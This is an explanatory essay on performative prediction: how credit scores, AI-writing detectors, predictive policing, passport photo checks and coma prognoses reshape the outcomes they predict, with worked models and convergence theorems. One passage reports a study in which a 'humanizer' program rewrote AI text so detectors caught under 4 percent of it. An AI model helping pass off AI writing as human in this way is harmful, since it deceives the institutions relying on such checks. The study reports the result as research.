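An institution can plan for applicants gaming its classifier. Suppose a bank wants borrowers with a credit score of at least 600, and applicants can easily add 20 points by moving money between accounts. The bank can set its limit at 620, so that people with a true score of 590 still fail. But an applicant with a true score of 605 now has to move money around to get a loan the bank wanted to give her anyway. And if some applicants can add the points more easily than others, the rule will partly measure that ability instead of creditworthiness.

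Whether adaptation helps or harms a classifier's accuracy depends on who adapts. Putting fur jackets on Sphynxes raises it, but putting one on a ferret to get it onto a cheaper feline policy would lower it. The effect also depends on whether the change affects what the classifier is meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. Buying the books changes only the proxy unless the child reads them, in which case the prediction might come true.

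#### Software that detects AI writing

Many schools and universities check students' work with programs that estimate whether a person or an AI system wrote a text. These programs can't observe the writing process, so they rely on features of the finished text. One common proxy is predictability, because text produced by language models tends to use words that a language model would rate as likely to come next.

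People writing in a second language often use common words and simple constructions, which are predictable. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors attributed about 61 percent of these essays to AI, but they made few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT replace the vocabulary in the TOEFL essays with richer, more native-sounding words, the average share wrongly flagged as AI fell to about 12 percent.

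Those detectors are now old, and the sample was small. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses a far larger sample of 135,389 document pairs from a professional editing service. Each pair contains a non-native writer's manuscript and the same manuscript after a native speaker edited it. Comparing the two versions keeps the author and topic the same, unlike comparing TOEFL candidates with American children. Across 13 detectors, false-positive rates on human writing ranged from 0.0 to 100.0 percent. A rate of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a detector is good, since one that never flags anything would also achieve it. One author works for Wordvice, an editing company, and such companies have an interest in how detectors treat edited text.

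Park and colleagues also found that the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. This makes adaptation harder than for the Sphynx owner, who knows that the program requires fur. A student who doesn't know which detector her university uses can't tell which way to change her style.

The kind of vocabulary that detectors flag may also have changed since 2023. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 published abstracts and on AI rewrites of them. In non-scientific prose, long words and academic vocabulary were associated with higher AI scores. Earlier detectors had flagged the TOEFL essays for plain vocabulary, so a student who learned in 2023 to choose more impressive words might now attract suspicion for them. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different detectors and kinds of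 text.

The same study tested a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text so that detectors will take it for human writing. After the program processed the AI-written abstracts, the detectors caught less than 4 percent of them. Yet light editing of the kind that many institutions permit was enough to trigger flags. People who want to deceive the detector can therefore adapt easily, while honest writers may not know they need to. The study covered only one humanizer and no student essays.

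None of this shows that human writers have changed how they write. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) provides the closest evidence, from word counts in the abstracts of scientific preprints. The word "delve", which ChatGPT was known to overuse, became much less common soon after people began pointing this out in early 2024. Other words that ChatGPT favours, such as "significant", kept becoming more common. This measured change fits the idea that authors delete words that would reveal they had used ChatGPT. But newer versions of ChatGPT may have used "delve" less often. Even if authors did remove it, they may have been worried about human readers rather than software.

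### Treatment

This route can make a prediction about an animal's future come true, but it can't make the program's verdict true, because no treatment can turn a Sphynx into something other than a cat. Suppose the insurer's own program rates hairless cats as likely to need expensive care, and the insurer triples their premiums. Some owners cancel their policies and put off visits to the vet, so minor skin infections become serious and the hairless cats do need more expensive care.

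The usual real-world example is a loan. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) describe a bank that estimates a high risk of default for an applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay and default more likely. They call the example simplified and offer no data for it. The example depends on how strongly interest rates affect default, which a bank could easily overestimate or underestimate.

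J-PAL's *Expanding Financial Access Via Credit Cards* describes an experiment in Mexico that tested whether interest rates affect default. Between 2007 and 2009, a bank randomly varied the terms of a credit card among 144,000 clients who were new to banking. About 19 percent defaulted during the experiment. Cutting the interest rate by 30 percentage points lowered default by 2.5 points, and it made no difference to the newest borrowers. Losing a job raised default by about seven times as much as that cut lowered it. So interest rates do affect default, as the bank example assumes, but in this population a very large change in the rate produced only a modest change in default. A scorecard that adds 2 or 3 points to someone's rate would probably cause few defaults through the rate alone.

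However, a credit score affects more than one rate, and it can also determine whether a person gets a loan, a higher credit limit or a chance to refinance an old debt. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, used a quirk in how American scores are calculated to measure the effect of the score itself. A lender's request for someone's credit report counts as an inquiry, and inquiries lower the score, but several inquiries within 14 days count as one. A person whose second inquiry comes just within the 14 days therefore gets a higher score than someone with an otherwise similar credit report whose second inquiry comes just after.

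The additional counted inquiry lowered the score by five points on average. This had no effect on default among people with clean records, but default over the next two years rose by 3.2 percentage points among people whose reports already contained serious problems. Duarte and Fonseca calculate that at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling for this second group. The rest could still reflect real differences in risk that the score detects.

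This is the best evidence for any of the five routes, because it shows a changed outcome and isolates the score as the cause. But the estimate applies only to people who made two inquiries about two weeks apart, and it doesn't show which of the lenders' reactions caused the extra defaults. The working paper is also new, so other economists have had little time to test its findings.

#### Why ordinary records rarely show this effect

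A bank can't usually detect the effect of its own predictions from its files. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that a model normally gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features. If a bank charges 25 percent interest to every applicant with large debts, and many of them default, the debts and the interest rate are both possible causes, and the bank has no applicants with large debts and a low rate to compare them with.

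Saving the predictions along with the outcomes is necessary for measuring the effect, but not generally sufficient. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify some conditions that make the effect measurable. A bank could add a little randomness to its predictions, so that similar applicants get different rates, as the Mexican experiment did. The predictions could also come in steps. If everyone just below a score of 600 pays a higher rate than everyone just above it, the bank can compare the two groups, who are almost the same in other respects. Duarte and Fonseca's 14-day cut-off works this way.

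#### What a scoring company would want

Self-fulfilling defaults are harmful and avoidable, but Duarte and Fonseca show that whether a company that sells scores has a reason to prevent them depends on how it measures success. Suppose that without any effect of the score, 20 of 100 low-scoring borrowers and 10 of 100 high-scoring borrowers would default, and that low scores cause 3 more defaults, raising the first number to 23. If the company had forecast 20 percent for the low-scoring group, the extra defaults make its forecast less accurate, so a company that aims for accurate forecasts has a reason to prevent them. But they also widen the gap between the groups, so the score better separates people who default from people who don't, and a company that aims for separation does better by its own measure.

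People also make predictions in order to decide how to treat someone. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help. If the help works, the prediction is wrong, which is what the district wanted. A doctor's prognosis can likewise help prevent the outcome it predicts, or help bring it about, when it guides the patient's care.

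### Recording

In the cat story, the company retrains its program on the clinics' feline records, which contain no Sphynxes. The records could also contain animals that are not cats. If the program accepts a long-haired rabbit and a receptionist doesn't notice, the next version will learn from a rabbit labelled "cat".

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) states that this kind of loop exists only if the decision affects what goes into the training data. If the clinics photographed every animal and a vet recorded its species, regardless of the program's output, the Sphynxes would be in the data with the right label, and retraining would not feed the old errors back in.

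Predictive policing is the most discussed example. Some police departments have sent patrols where software predicted crimes would occur. The software learns from records of past crimes, but police record many crimes, especially drug offences, only where officers go looking for them. A patrol therefore adds to the records of the place it visits, and those records lead to more patrols there.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold predictive policing software to American police departments. They ran it on the Oakland police's records of drug crimes, and used a national health survey to estimate where in the city people actually used drugs. By that estimate, drug use was spread across much of Oakland, while the recorded crimes were concentrated in a few neighbourhoods with mostly non-white and poor residents. The algorithm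 would have sent officers to those neighbourhoods, targeting Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

The simulation then added feedback by having each patrol visit raise the number of recorded crimes in that place by 20 percent. As the new records came in, the algorithm predicted still more crime in the places it had already chosen.

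#### An urn with two colours of ball

Ensign and colleagues explained this pattern with a simple model in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each neighbourhood. Every morning the police draw a ball at random, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls stand for the crime records, and the draw for the software's prediction.

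Suppose the neighbourhoods, North and South, have exactly the same amount of crime, and a patrol always discovers one. The urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | North balls | South balls | Chance of patrolling North | Patrol goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | North |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 | North |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 | South |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 | North |

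By the fifth morning the urn holds four North balls and two South balls, so the chance of another patrol in North is 2/3. The police have recorded three crimes in North and one in South. An officer who looked at these records would conclude that North had more crime, but the only difference between the neighbourhoods was the luck of the first draw.

The imbalance tends to persist. The chance that the first three patrols all go to North is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the same is true of South, so the first three patrols go to a single neighbourhood half the time. If the police tossed a coin every morning instead, this would happen only a quarter of the time. Over the years the share of North balls settles, and with this starting urn it is as likely to settle at 90 percent as at 50 percent or any other value.

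A small real difference in crime produces a much larger difference in patrols. If patrols discover a crime on 60 percent of days in North and 50 percent in South, a fair division would give North about 55 percent of the patrols. In the urn model, North's share slowly approaches 100 percent. The records correctly show more crime in North, but they increasingly exaggerate the difference.

The model leaves out things that would weaken the loop. Residents report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby, and Ensign and colleagues found that such reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. Patrols might also prevent crime, as Perdomo and colleagues mention. More patrols in North could then mean fewer crimes there, which would make the prediction partly self-defeating.

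Both studies are simulations. The Oakland police records and the algorithm are real, but the patrols are hypothetical and the 20 percent increase is an assumption. The studies show that such software can direct officers towards places that the police have already watched closely, and that ordinary retraining would not correct this. They don't measure what happened in any city that used the software.

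### Equipment

Products and procedures can put a case at a disadvantage even when nobody refuses it. Once most clinics in the town use the cat program, other companies will design for the animals it accepts. An automatic feeder opens when its camera detects fur. The insurer's price list has rows only for long-haired and short-haired cats. The dosing chart on the clinic wall is based on a furred cat's ability to stay warm under anaesthetic. Each of these makes owning a Sphynx a little more expensive and inconvenient, though none of the companies has made a decision about Sphynxes.

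These effects can also outlast the error. The software company could correct its program with a single update, but the feeders would still be in people's kitchens and the chart would still be on the wall.

The British government's online passport service is built around the photographs that an automated check accepts. An applicant uploads a photo, and software checks whether it meets the rules, for instance that the eyes are open, the mouth is closed and the face stands out from the background. In *UK passport photo checker shows bias against dark-skinned women* (2020), BBC News reported a test of the checker with more than 1,000 photographs of politicians from several countries. The checker rated photos of 22 percent of dark-skinned women as poor quality, compared with 14 percent of light-skinned women, 15 percent of dark-skinned men and 9 percent of light-skinned men. It also reported that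 one Black student's mouth seemed to be open when it was closed.

The government knew about the problem before it launched the service. *New Scientist* reported in 2019 that officials' own research had found that people with very dark or very light skin had trouble getting a photo accepted, but that officials had judged the overall performance good enough to go ahead. Like the company in the cat story, they were satisfied with the average.

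Applicants can submit a photo that the checker has failed. The student did so, with a note explaining that her mouth was closed, and the passport office accepted it. She got her passport, but only after extra work that most applicants avoid. Others might give up on the website and pay for a professional photo or fill in a paper form, which costs more than applying online.

The BBC's figures are evidence that the easy procedure excludes some groups more than others. They come from a test with politicians' portraits, which may be better or worse than the photos ordinary applicants take at home, and they don't show how many people changed their behavior as a result. If many dark-skinned applicants switched to paper forms, the website would receive fewer of the photos it handles badly, and its failure rate would fall without any change to the software.

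## When does the loop settle, and on what?

When a company retrains its classifier on a changed world and deploys the new version, that version can change the world again. This cycle might go on forever, or it might settle. Economists faced the same question about forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described.

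In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts in a separate paper. All three replied with formal arguments that a forecast can allow for people's reaction to it and still come true. Their arguments assumed that the reaction is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

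### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose the radio station forecasts delays on a bridge where drivers would wait 60 minutes without a forecast. Each minute of delay it forecasts sends enough drivers to the tunnel to shorten the real delay by one minute. If the station forecasts 60 minutes, the bridge is clear, and if it forecasts no delay, drivers wait the full 60 minutes. If it forecasts 30 minutes, the delay is 30 minutes. If *R*(*d*) is the delay that follows a forecast of *d* minutes, a forecast is accurate when *R*(*d*) = *d*. Here *R*(*d*) = 60 − *d*, so the only accurate forecast is 30 minutes.

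Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, explain the general argument with a pencil and a square. The forecast runs along the bottom of the square and the resulting delay up the side, both from 0 to 60 minutes. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the forecast equals the delay. The pencil traces the delay that follows each forecast, from a forecast of zero on the left edge to a forecast of 60 on the right. Unless it is lifted off the paper, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and wherever it does, the forecast comes true.

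This proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. Suppose the station uses each day's delay as the next day's forecast. Starting from 60 minutes, its forecasts alternate between 60 and 0 and never settle. If drivers react half as strongly, so that *R*(*d*) = 60 − *d*/2, the correct forecast is 40 minutes. The same procedure then gives 60, 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and gets steadily closer to 40.

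The 1954 result strongly influenced economics. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on it in 1961 when he developed the theory of rational expectations, in which people's forecasts of the economy are correct on average. The same paper mentions a lasting objection from Henshel (1995) that social reactions are rarely continuous. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating forecasts have at least one correct alternative.

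How plausible the assumption of continuity is depends largely on who reacts. A single driver either takes the tunnel or doesn't, but thousands of drivers with different amounts of patience will switch gradually as the forecast gets worse, so the assumption is fairly plausible for traffic. It is less plausible for a breed registry, which can change its rule for every kitten in one meeting.

Suppose the drivers do react abruptly, because they all use an app that sends them to the tunnel whenever the forecast is above 20 minutes. The delay is then 60 minutes if the forecast is 20 minutes or less and zero if it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by randomising. The station could forecast 20 minutes on a random third of days and 20 minutes and one second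 on the rest. The forecast and the delay would then both average about 20 minutes, although every forecast would be wrong by at least 20 minutes.

Forecasts that match outcomes on average are called calibrated. Perdomo's result covers a stricter version, in which forecasts must also match outcomes on average within many groups of cases that the forecaster specifies in advance. His method uses an existing type of algorithm that stays calibrated even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make it fail. The forecaster runs it for *n* rounds, keeps the predictor from every round, and picks one of them at random for each new case. With suitable algorithms, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, about as fast as in ordinary learning, however abruptly the world reacts to the predictions.

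### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues brought the question into machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each person or animal. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty. With squared loss, a common choice, a model that gives an event a 0.7 chance gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens.

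Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss on fixed data. In performative prediction, the data depend on θ. The distribution map *D* takes a model θ and returns *D*(θ), the population and outcomes that result from deploying it. In the cat story, *D* takes the fur rule and returns a town with very few Sphynxes. A model's performative risk is its average loss in the world that its own deployment produces:

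PR(θ) = E<sub>*z* ~ *D*(θ)</sub> [ℓ(*z*; θ)]

Here *z* is a case from that world and E is the average over all such cases. The model appears twice in the formula because it both makes the predictions and helps determine the cases.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. Developers can check for stability by comparing all the candidates on the data they already have. To check for optimality, they would have to evaluate each candidate in the world it would create, but they have seen only one of those worlds. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this makes optimality much harder to certify.

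Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces give its developers no reason to doubt it. Perdomo proves that a model can be stable and perfectly calibrated and still have the highest performative risk of all the candidates.

A variation on Merton's bank shows how this can happen. Suppose depositors believe a published forecast so completely that the bank's chance of failing equals the forecast. Every forecast is then calibrated, so a forecaster who published 50 percent and checked the results would find nothing to correct. Yet that forecast has an average squared loss of 0.25, the highest possible here, while forecasts of 0 and 100 percent are always right.

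### A coin that reacts to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues use imaginary red and blue coins to show how a stable model can differ from an optimal one. The model predicts that a red coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + θ. The true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects it. The formulas for blue coins have minus signs in place of the plus signs, so it is enough to follow the red ones.

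Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. Before anyone deploys a model, a red coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, so training gives θ = 0.2. This is the static solution, the best model if deployment doesn't change the outcomes. But deploying it raises the chance of heads to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.75, and retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.25. Deploying that model raises the chance to 76.25 percent, and retraining again gives θ = 0.2625. The steps keep shrinking, and θ approaches μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.75, or about 0.267. At that value the predicted chance of heads equals the actual chance, so this is the stable model.

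The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.4.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model has the lowest loss even though it predicts 90 percent heads when the coin lands heads only 80 percent of the time. Squared loss is the coin's unpredictability, which is the chance of heads times the chance of tails, plus the square of the gap between the predicted and true chance of heads. For the stable model these parts are 0.179 and zero. For the optimal model they are 0.16 and 0.01, which add up to 0.17. The optimal model's exaggerated prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and this lowers the loss by more than the exaggeration adds.

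The optimal model, θ = 0.4, isn't stable. If the developers deployed it and then kept retraining in the usual way, they would get 0.3, then 0.275, and end up back near 0.267.

#### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two terms, one for each way a new model can lower it. Suppose developers are thinking of replacing model φ, which is in use, with model θ. The performative risk of θ is its loss in the world that φ has produced, *D*(φ), plus the change in its loss when the world moves from *D*(φ) to *D*(θ). Lowering the first term is learning, or fitting the world as it is, and lowering the second is steering, or moving the world to where the model's loss is lower.

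Suppose the developers replace the stable coin model with the optimal one. On the current coin, which lands heads 76.7 percent of the time, the new model has a loss of 0.197, compared with 0.179 for the old one, so it describes the current coin less accurately. Then the coin reacts to the new model and the loss falls by 0.027 to 0.170, which means the whole improvement over the old model comes from steering the coin.

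For a coin this is harmless, but it would not be for loan defaults.

### When does retraining converge?

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever model the developers start with, if

ε < γ/β

As in the coin example, ε limits how far the world moves when the model changes. If the model's parameters change by some amount, the population may move by at most ε times that amount. The population's movement is measured by the earth mover's distance. If two populations are pictured as piles of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much earth is moved and how far.

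The other two symbols, γ and β, describe the loss function. The loss, plotted against the parameters, has to form a bowl with the best model at the bottom. The number γ is the least curvature the bowl has anywhere. The flatter the bowl, the farther a small disturbance can move its lowest point. The number β limits the size of the disturbance by limiting how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

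β/γ limits how far the best model moves when the data move by one unit, and ε limits how far the data move when the model moves by one unit. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round brings the model closer to the stable one. For the coin, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.25, so εβ/γ is 0.25 and each round leaves a quarter of the remaining gap. For the bridge, β and γ are again equal, so εβ/γ is just ε. If each minute of forecast delay removes a full minute of actual delay, ε is 1 and the forecasts alternate forever, but if it removes half a minute, ε is 0.5 and they settle.

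If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perdomo and colleagues show by example that dropping any one of the assumptions can keep retraining from ever settling. In one example, the loss is a straight line instead of a bowl, and the model keeps jumping between two extremes no matter how weak the reaction is.

Every stable model is also provably within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimal one, where *L* is the most that the loss can change when a case moves by one unit. This is reassuring if the world barely reacts, but for the coin the limit is 0.5, half the range θ can take, while the actual gap is 0.133. In an application where nobody knows the optimal model, such a loose limit would be little help in estimating how much better that model is than the stable one.

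Developers can work out β and γ from the loss function they choose, but they don't choose ε, the world's sensitivity to the model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that the world follows a fixed response function, or to verify how sensitive it is. They suggest reading such theorems as conditional statements that support ordinary retraining if the world reacts mildly.

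### A model of the town's cats

The coin has one stable model, but the town in the cat story can have two, which produce very different numbers of Sphynxes. A small population model with invented figures shows this.

The town always has 5,000 cats, of which 50 are hairless at the start. Each generation, the number of hairless cats is multiplied by

1.2 × (1 − 0.6*q*)

where *q* is the share of vets and registries that use the fur rule. If none of them use it, hairless cats are popular enough to increase by 20 percent per generation. If all of them use it, the inconvenience to owners cuts the number of hairless kittens by 60 percent, and the multiplier falls to 1.2 × 0.4 = 0.48. The number of hairless cats then drops from 50 to 24, then 12, then 6.

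Fybish and Susnjak describe loops in which decisions change the relative sizes of two groups and, in extreme cases, make one group disappear from the training data.

Hairless cats start to decline once *q*, the share of vets and registries using the fur rule, passes about 28 percent, because the multiplier then drops below 1. If a quarter use the rule, hairless cats still increase by 2 percent per generation, but if a third use it, they decrease by 4 percent. A company with a tenth of the market could not make hairless cats rare in this town, whatever its classifier did, because their number would still grow by almost 13 percent per generation.

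Among other things, the model leaves out the furred carriers that would keep producing a few hairless kittens. It also leaves out the possibility that breeders might give up altogether once there were too few buyers, which would speed up the decline.

### Two stable outcomes

Now suppose the vets and registries use the shape rule, the classifier from the 10,000-photo example that judges by outline and misclassifies 2 percent of every group. Hairless cats are no worse off than others, so their number grows by 20 percent per generation. After nine generations it reaches 250, where we assume limited demand stops the growth.

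In each world, the company retrains on 5,000 photos of the town's cats, with hairless cats in their true proportion, and 5,000 photos of other things. This mix represents Sphynxes more accurately than the clinics' records did.

| | Errors by the fur rule | Errors by the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| After three generations of the fur rule (6 hairless cats) | 6 | 200 |
| After nine generations of the shape rule (250 hairless cats) | 250 | 200 |

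One town has used the fur rule and the other the shape rule. In each town, the rule in use makes fewer errors than the other rule, so retraining keeps it. Both rules are therefore stable, each in the world it has produced. A developer in either town who carefully compared the two on fresh data would conclude that the town was already using the better one.

Performative risk scores each rule in the world that its use produces. The fur rule has a much lower performative risk, with 6 errors in 10,000 photos compared with 200 for the shape rule. A company minimising performative risk would therefore choose the fur rule, even in a town where the shape rule was working well. At first its errors would rise from 200 to 250, because the fur rule describes that town less accurately. They would fall to 6 only as the hairless cats disappeared, so the gain would come entirely from steering.

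The company is using performative risk correctly, but with a loss that counts only errors, the measure gives no weight to the cats. Perdomo notes that a loss function can also include the outcomes people want. If the company added a penalty for each of the 244 hairless cats missing from the first town, someone would have to decide how large it should be, and the shape rule would have the lower risk once the penalty exceeded about 0.8 of an error per cat.

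#### Why the theorem doesn't rule this out

The convergence theorem guarantees a single stable model, but the cat town doesn't meet its conditions. The theorem assumes that developers can adjust the parameters smoothly and that the loss is bowl-shaped. In the town, they choose between two rules by counting errors, so the best choice switches abruptly from fur to shape when the number of hairless cats passes 200.

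The town's reaction is abrupt as well. If *q* stays slightly below 28 percent, hairless cats eventually reach 250, and if it stays slightly above, they die out. A tiny change in *q* can therefore greatly change the final population, and no value of ε is large enough to bound that effect. Blending the two rules into one adjustable classifier would remove the sudden switch in training but not the tipping point in the population.

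Two stable outcomes can also occur when the response is smooth. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) gives an example in which the chance of an event rises along an S-shaped curve as the forecast rises. The event never happens when the forecast is 0 percent and always happens when it is 100 percent, so both forecasts are stable and have no loss. On this curve, a developer who started at 30 percent and kept retraining would get forecasts of about 38, 54, 76 and 94 percent, approaching 100. One who started at 20 percent would get 17, 11 and 2 percent, approaching zero.

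The dividing line is at about 23 percent. A forecast of exactly that value would match the event's true chance, so it would also count as performatively stable, but even the slightest error would grow with each round of retraining. In this literature, "stable" means only that retraining leaves a model unchanged, not that the model will return to that point after a disturbance.

### When the world remembers earlier models

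In the distribution map of Perdomo and colleagues, the population depends only on the model currently deployed. If developers deploy the same model in two different years, they get the same population both times, regardless of what they deployed in between. This may be a reasonable assumption for drivers who check a new forecast each morning, but it is a poor one for cats, because the number of kittens depends on how many cats the last generation left.

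Brown and colleagues replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the current population and the deployed model and returns the next population. If the population reacts mildly enough, keeping one model in use brings the population to a resting point that depends only on that model. They define a model's long-run loss as its loss at that resting point. They look for a stable pair of a population and a model, rather than a stable model alone. In a stable pair, deploying the model leaves the population unchanged, and retraining on that population returns the same model. The cat town has two stable pairs, the fur rule with no hairless cats and the shape rule with 250 hairless cats.

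Memory makes it harder for retraining to settle. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable pair if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now also limits the effect of the previous population on the next one. This is stricter than the condition without memory, and they show with an example that the extra strictness is necessary.

Suppose a price equals 1 plus 0.6 times its forecast, and the forecaster uses each price as the next forecast. Starting from 1, the forecasts go to 1.6, 1.96 and 2.18, and settle at 2.5. Now suppose the price also includes 0.6 times the previous price. Starting from 1 again, the forecasts go to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and grow without limit.

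People may also learn about a new model at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants who changed their financial details to suit a lender's model. One group reacted to each new version immediately, and the other two were one and two versions behind. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest, and the gap later closed. When the lender retrained only every third round, to let everyone catch up, the gap was 2.09 percent. The applicants' details came from a real credit dataset, but the researchers chose how the applicants would react.

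When the company retrains can decide which of the two outcomes the cat town reaches. Suppose the town starts with 50 hairless cats and the company, aware of the problem, deploys the shape rule. One generation later there are 60 hairless cats. If the company retrains now, the fur rule makes 60 errors and the shape rule 200, so training switches to the fur rule and the decline begins. The company would have to keep the shape rule for eight generations, until there were about 215 hairless cats, before ordinary retraining would keep it too. Until then, the company's own tests would show that the fur rule was more accurate.

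The shift towards the fur rule is much quicker. In the town with 250 hairless cats, using the fur rule for a single generation cuts their number to 120. Retraining then favours the fur rule, and the company would need to go back to the shape rule for three generations to undo the effects of that single generation.

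## Does rising accuracy show that the classifier was right?

After three generations of the fur rule, the town's 5,000 cats include 6 hairless ones, down from 50. Suppose the company repeats its original test, on 5,000 photos of these cats and 5,000 photos of other things. The program makes 6 mistakes instead of 50, so its accuracy rises from 99.5 to 99.94 percent, although nobody has changed the program and it still rejects every hairless cat.

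If somebody has noted which cats are hairless, the company can find the cause by taking the program's new accuracy on each group and combining the groups in their old proportions. With 50 hairless cats in 10,000 photos, the result is again 99.5 percent, so the whole rise came from the change in the town's cats. A company that has kept its original test photos can also check this with little effort by running the program on them again, which would give the same 99.5 percent.

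Fresh photos become less useful as the number of hairless cats shrinks. If the company tests a random 1,000 of the 10,000 photos, the chance of drawing no hairless cats is about 0.5 percent at first and 53 percent when only 6 are left. Without any in the sample, the company cannot calculate an accuracy for hairless cats.

A vet can look at a Sphynx that the classifier rejected and see that it is a cat. Predictions about the future are harder to check, because acting on a prediction can prevent the outcome that would have shown it was wrong.

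### Forty patients labelled hopeless

A hypothetical hospital has 100 coma patients, all on life support. A model labels 40 of them hopeless. The doctors trust the model and withdraw life support from those 40, who all die. When the hospital reviews the model's record, it finds 40 predictions of death and 40 deaths. But 8 of those patients would have lived if treatment had continued.

Suppose that 45 of the other 60 patients live and 15 die.

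| | Treatment continues for everyone | Doctors follow the model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hopeless, die | 32 | 40 |
| Labelled hopeless, live | 8 | 0 |
| Not labelled hopeless, die | 15 | 15 |
| Not labelled hopeless, live | 45 | 45 |
| Correct labels | 77 | 85 |

Following the model raises its accuracy from 77 to 85 percent because each of the 8 avoidable deaths turned a wrong prediction into a right one.

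The hospital sees only the right-hand column. If its doctors had chosen 40 patients by lottery and withdrawn their life support, those 40 would have died too, and the lottery would have had the same perfect record. So the 40 deaths are no evidence that the model can identify patients who are beyond help.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls the prediction "transformative" for the 8 of the 40 patients whose outcome it changed. For the other 32, the prediction was "operative", because they would have died anyway and it changed only how they died. Operative predictions do less harm, but they also prevent doctors from learning, because the hospital's records don't distinguish the 32 from the 8.

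*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* makes the same point with an imaginary patient, Hans, who is 62 and in a coma after his heart stopped. His doctors expect him to have an extremely poor quality of life at best, and they and his family agree to end treatment. According to the paper, this can be a highly reasonable decision. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will find out, so they can't learn from the mistake.

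### Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest

Doctors face this problem with patients whose hearts have stopped. The brain runs short of oxygen, and many patients remain in a coma after doctors restart the heart. Doctors then use examinations, scans and blood tests to predict who will recover. Most of these predictions come from people reading standard tests rather than from software, but they are hard to check for the same reason.

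According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, withdrawal of life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States and happens in 40 to 80 percent of comatose survivors. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that death from brain injury among the patients studied almost always followed withdrawal of care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was still unclear.

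#### How many might have recovered?

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked experts to judge cases in which the records don't show whether the patient could have recovered. The study covered 2,391 patients from one centre in Pittsburgh, all unresponsive after cardiac arrest. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 were brain-dead or still unresponsive at discharge. The other 1,431 were the uncertain cases. Among them, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, possibly after less intensive treatment than they could have had.

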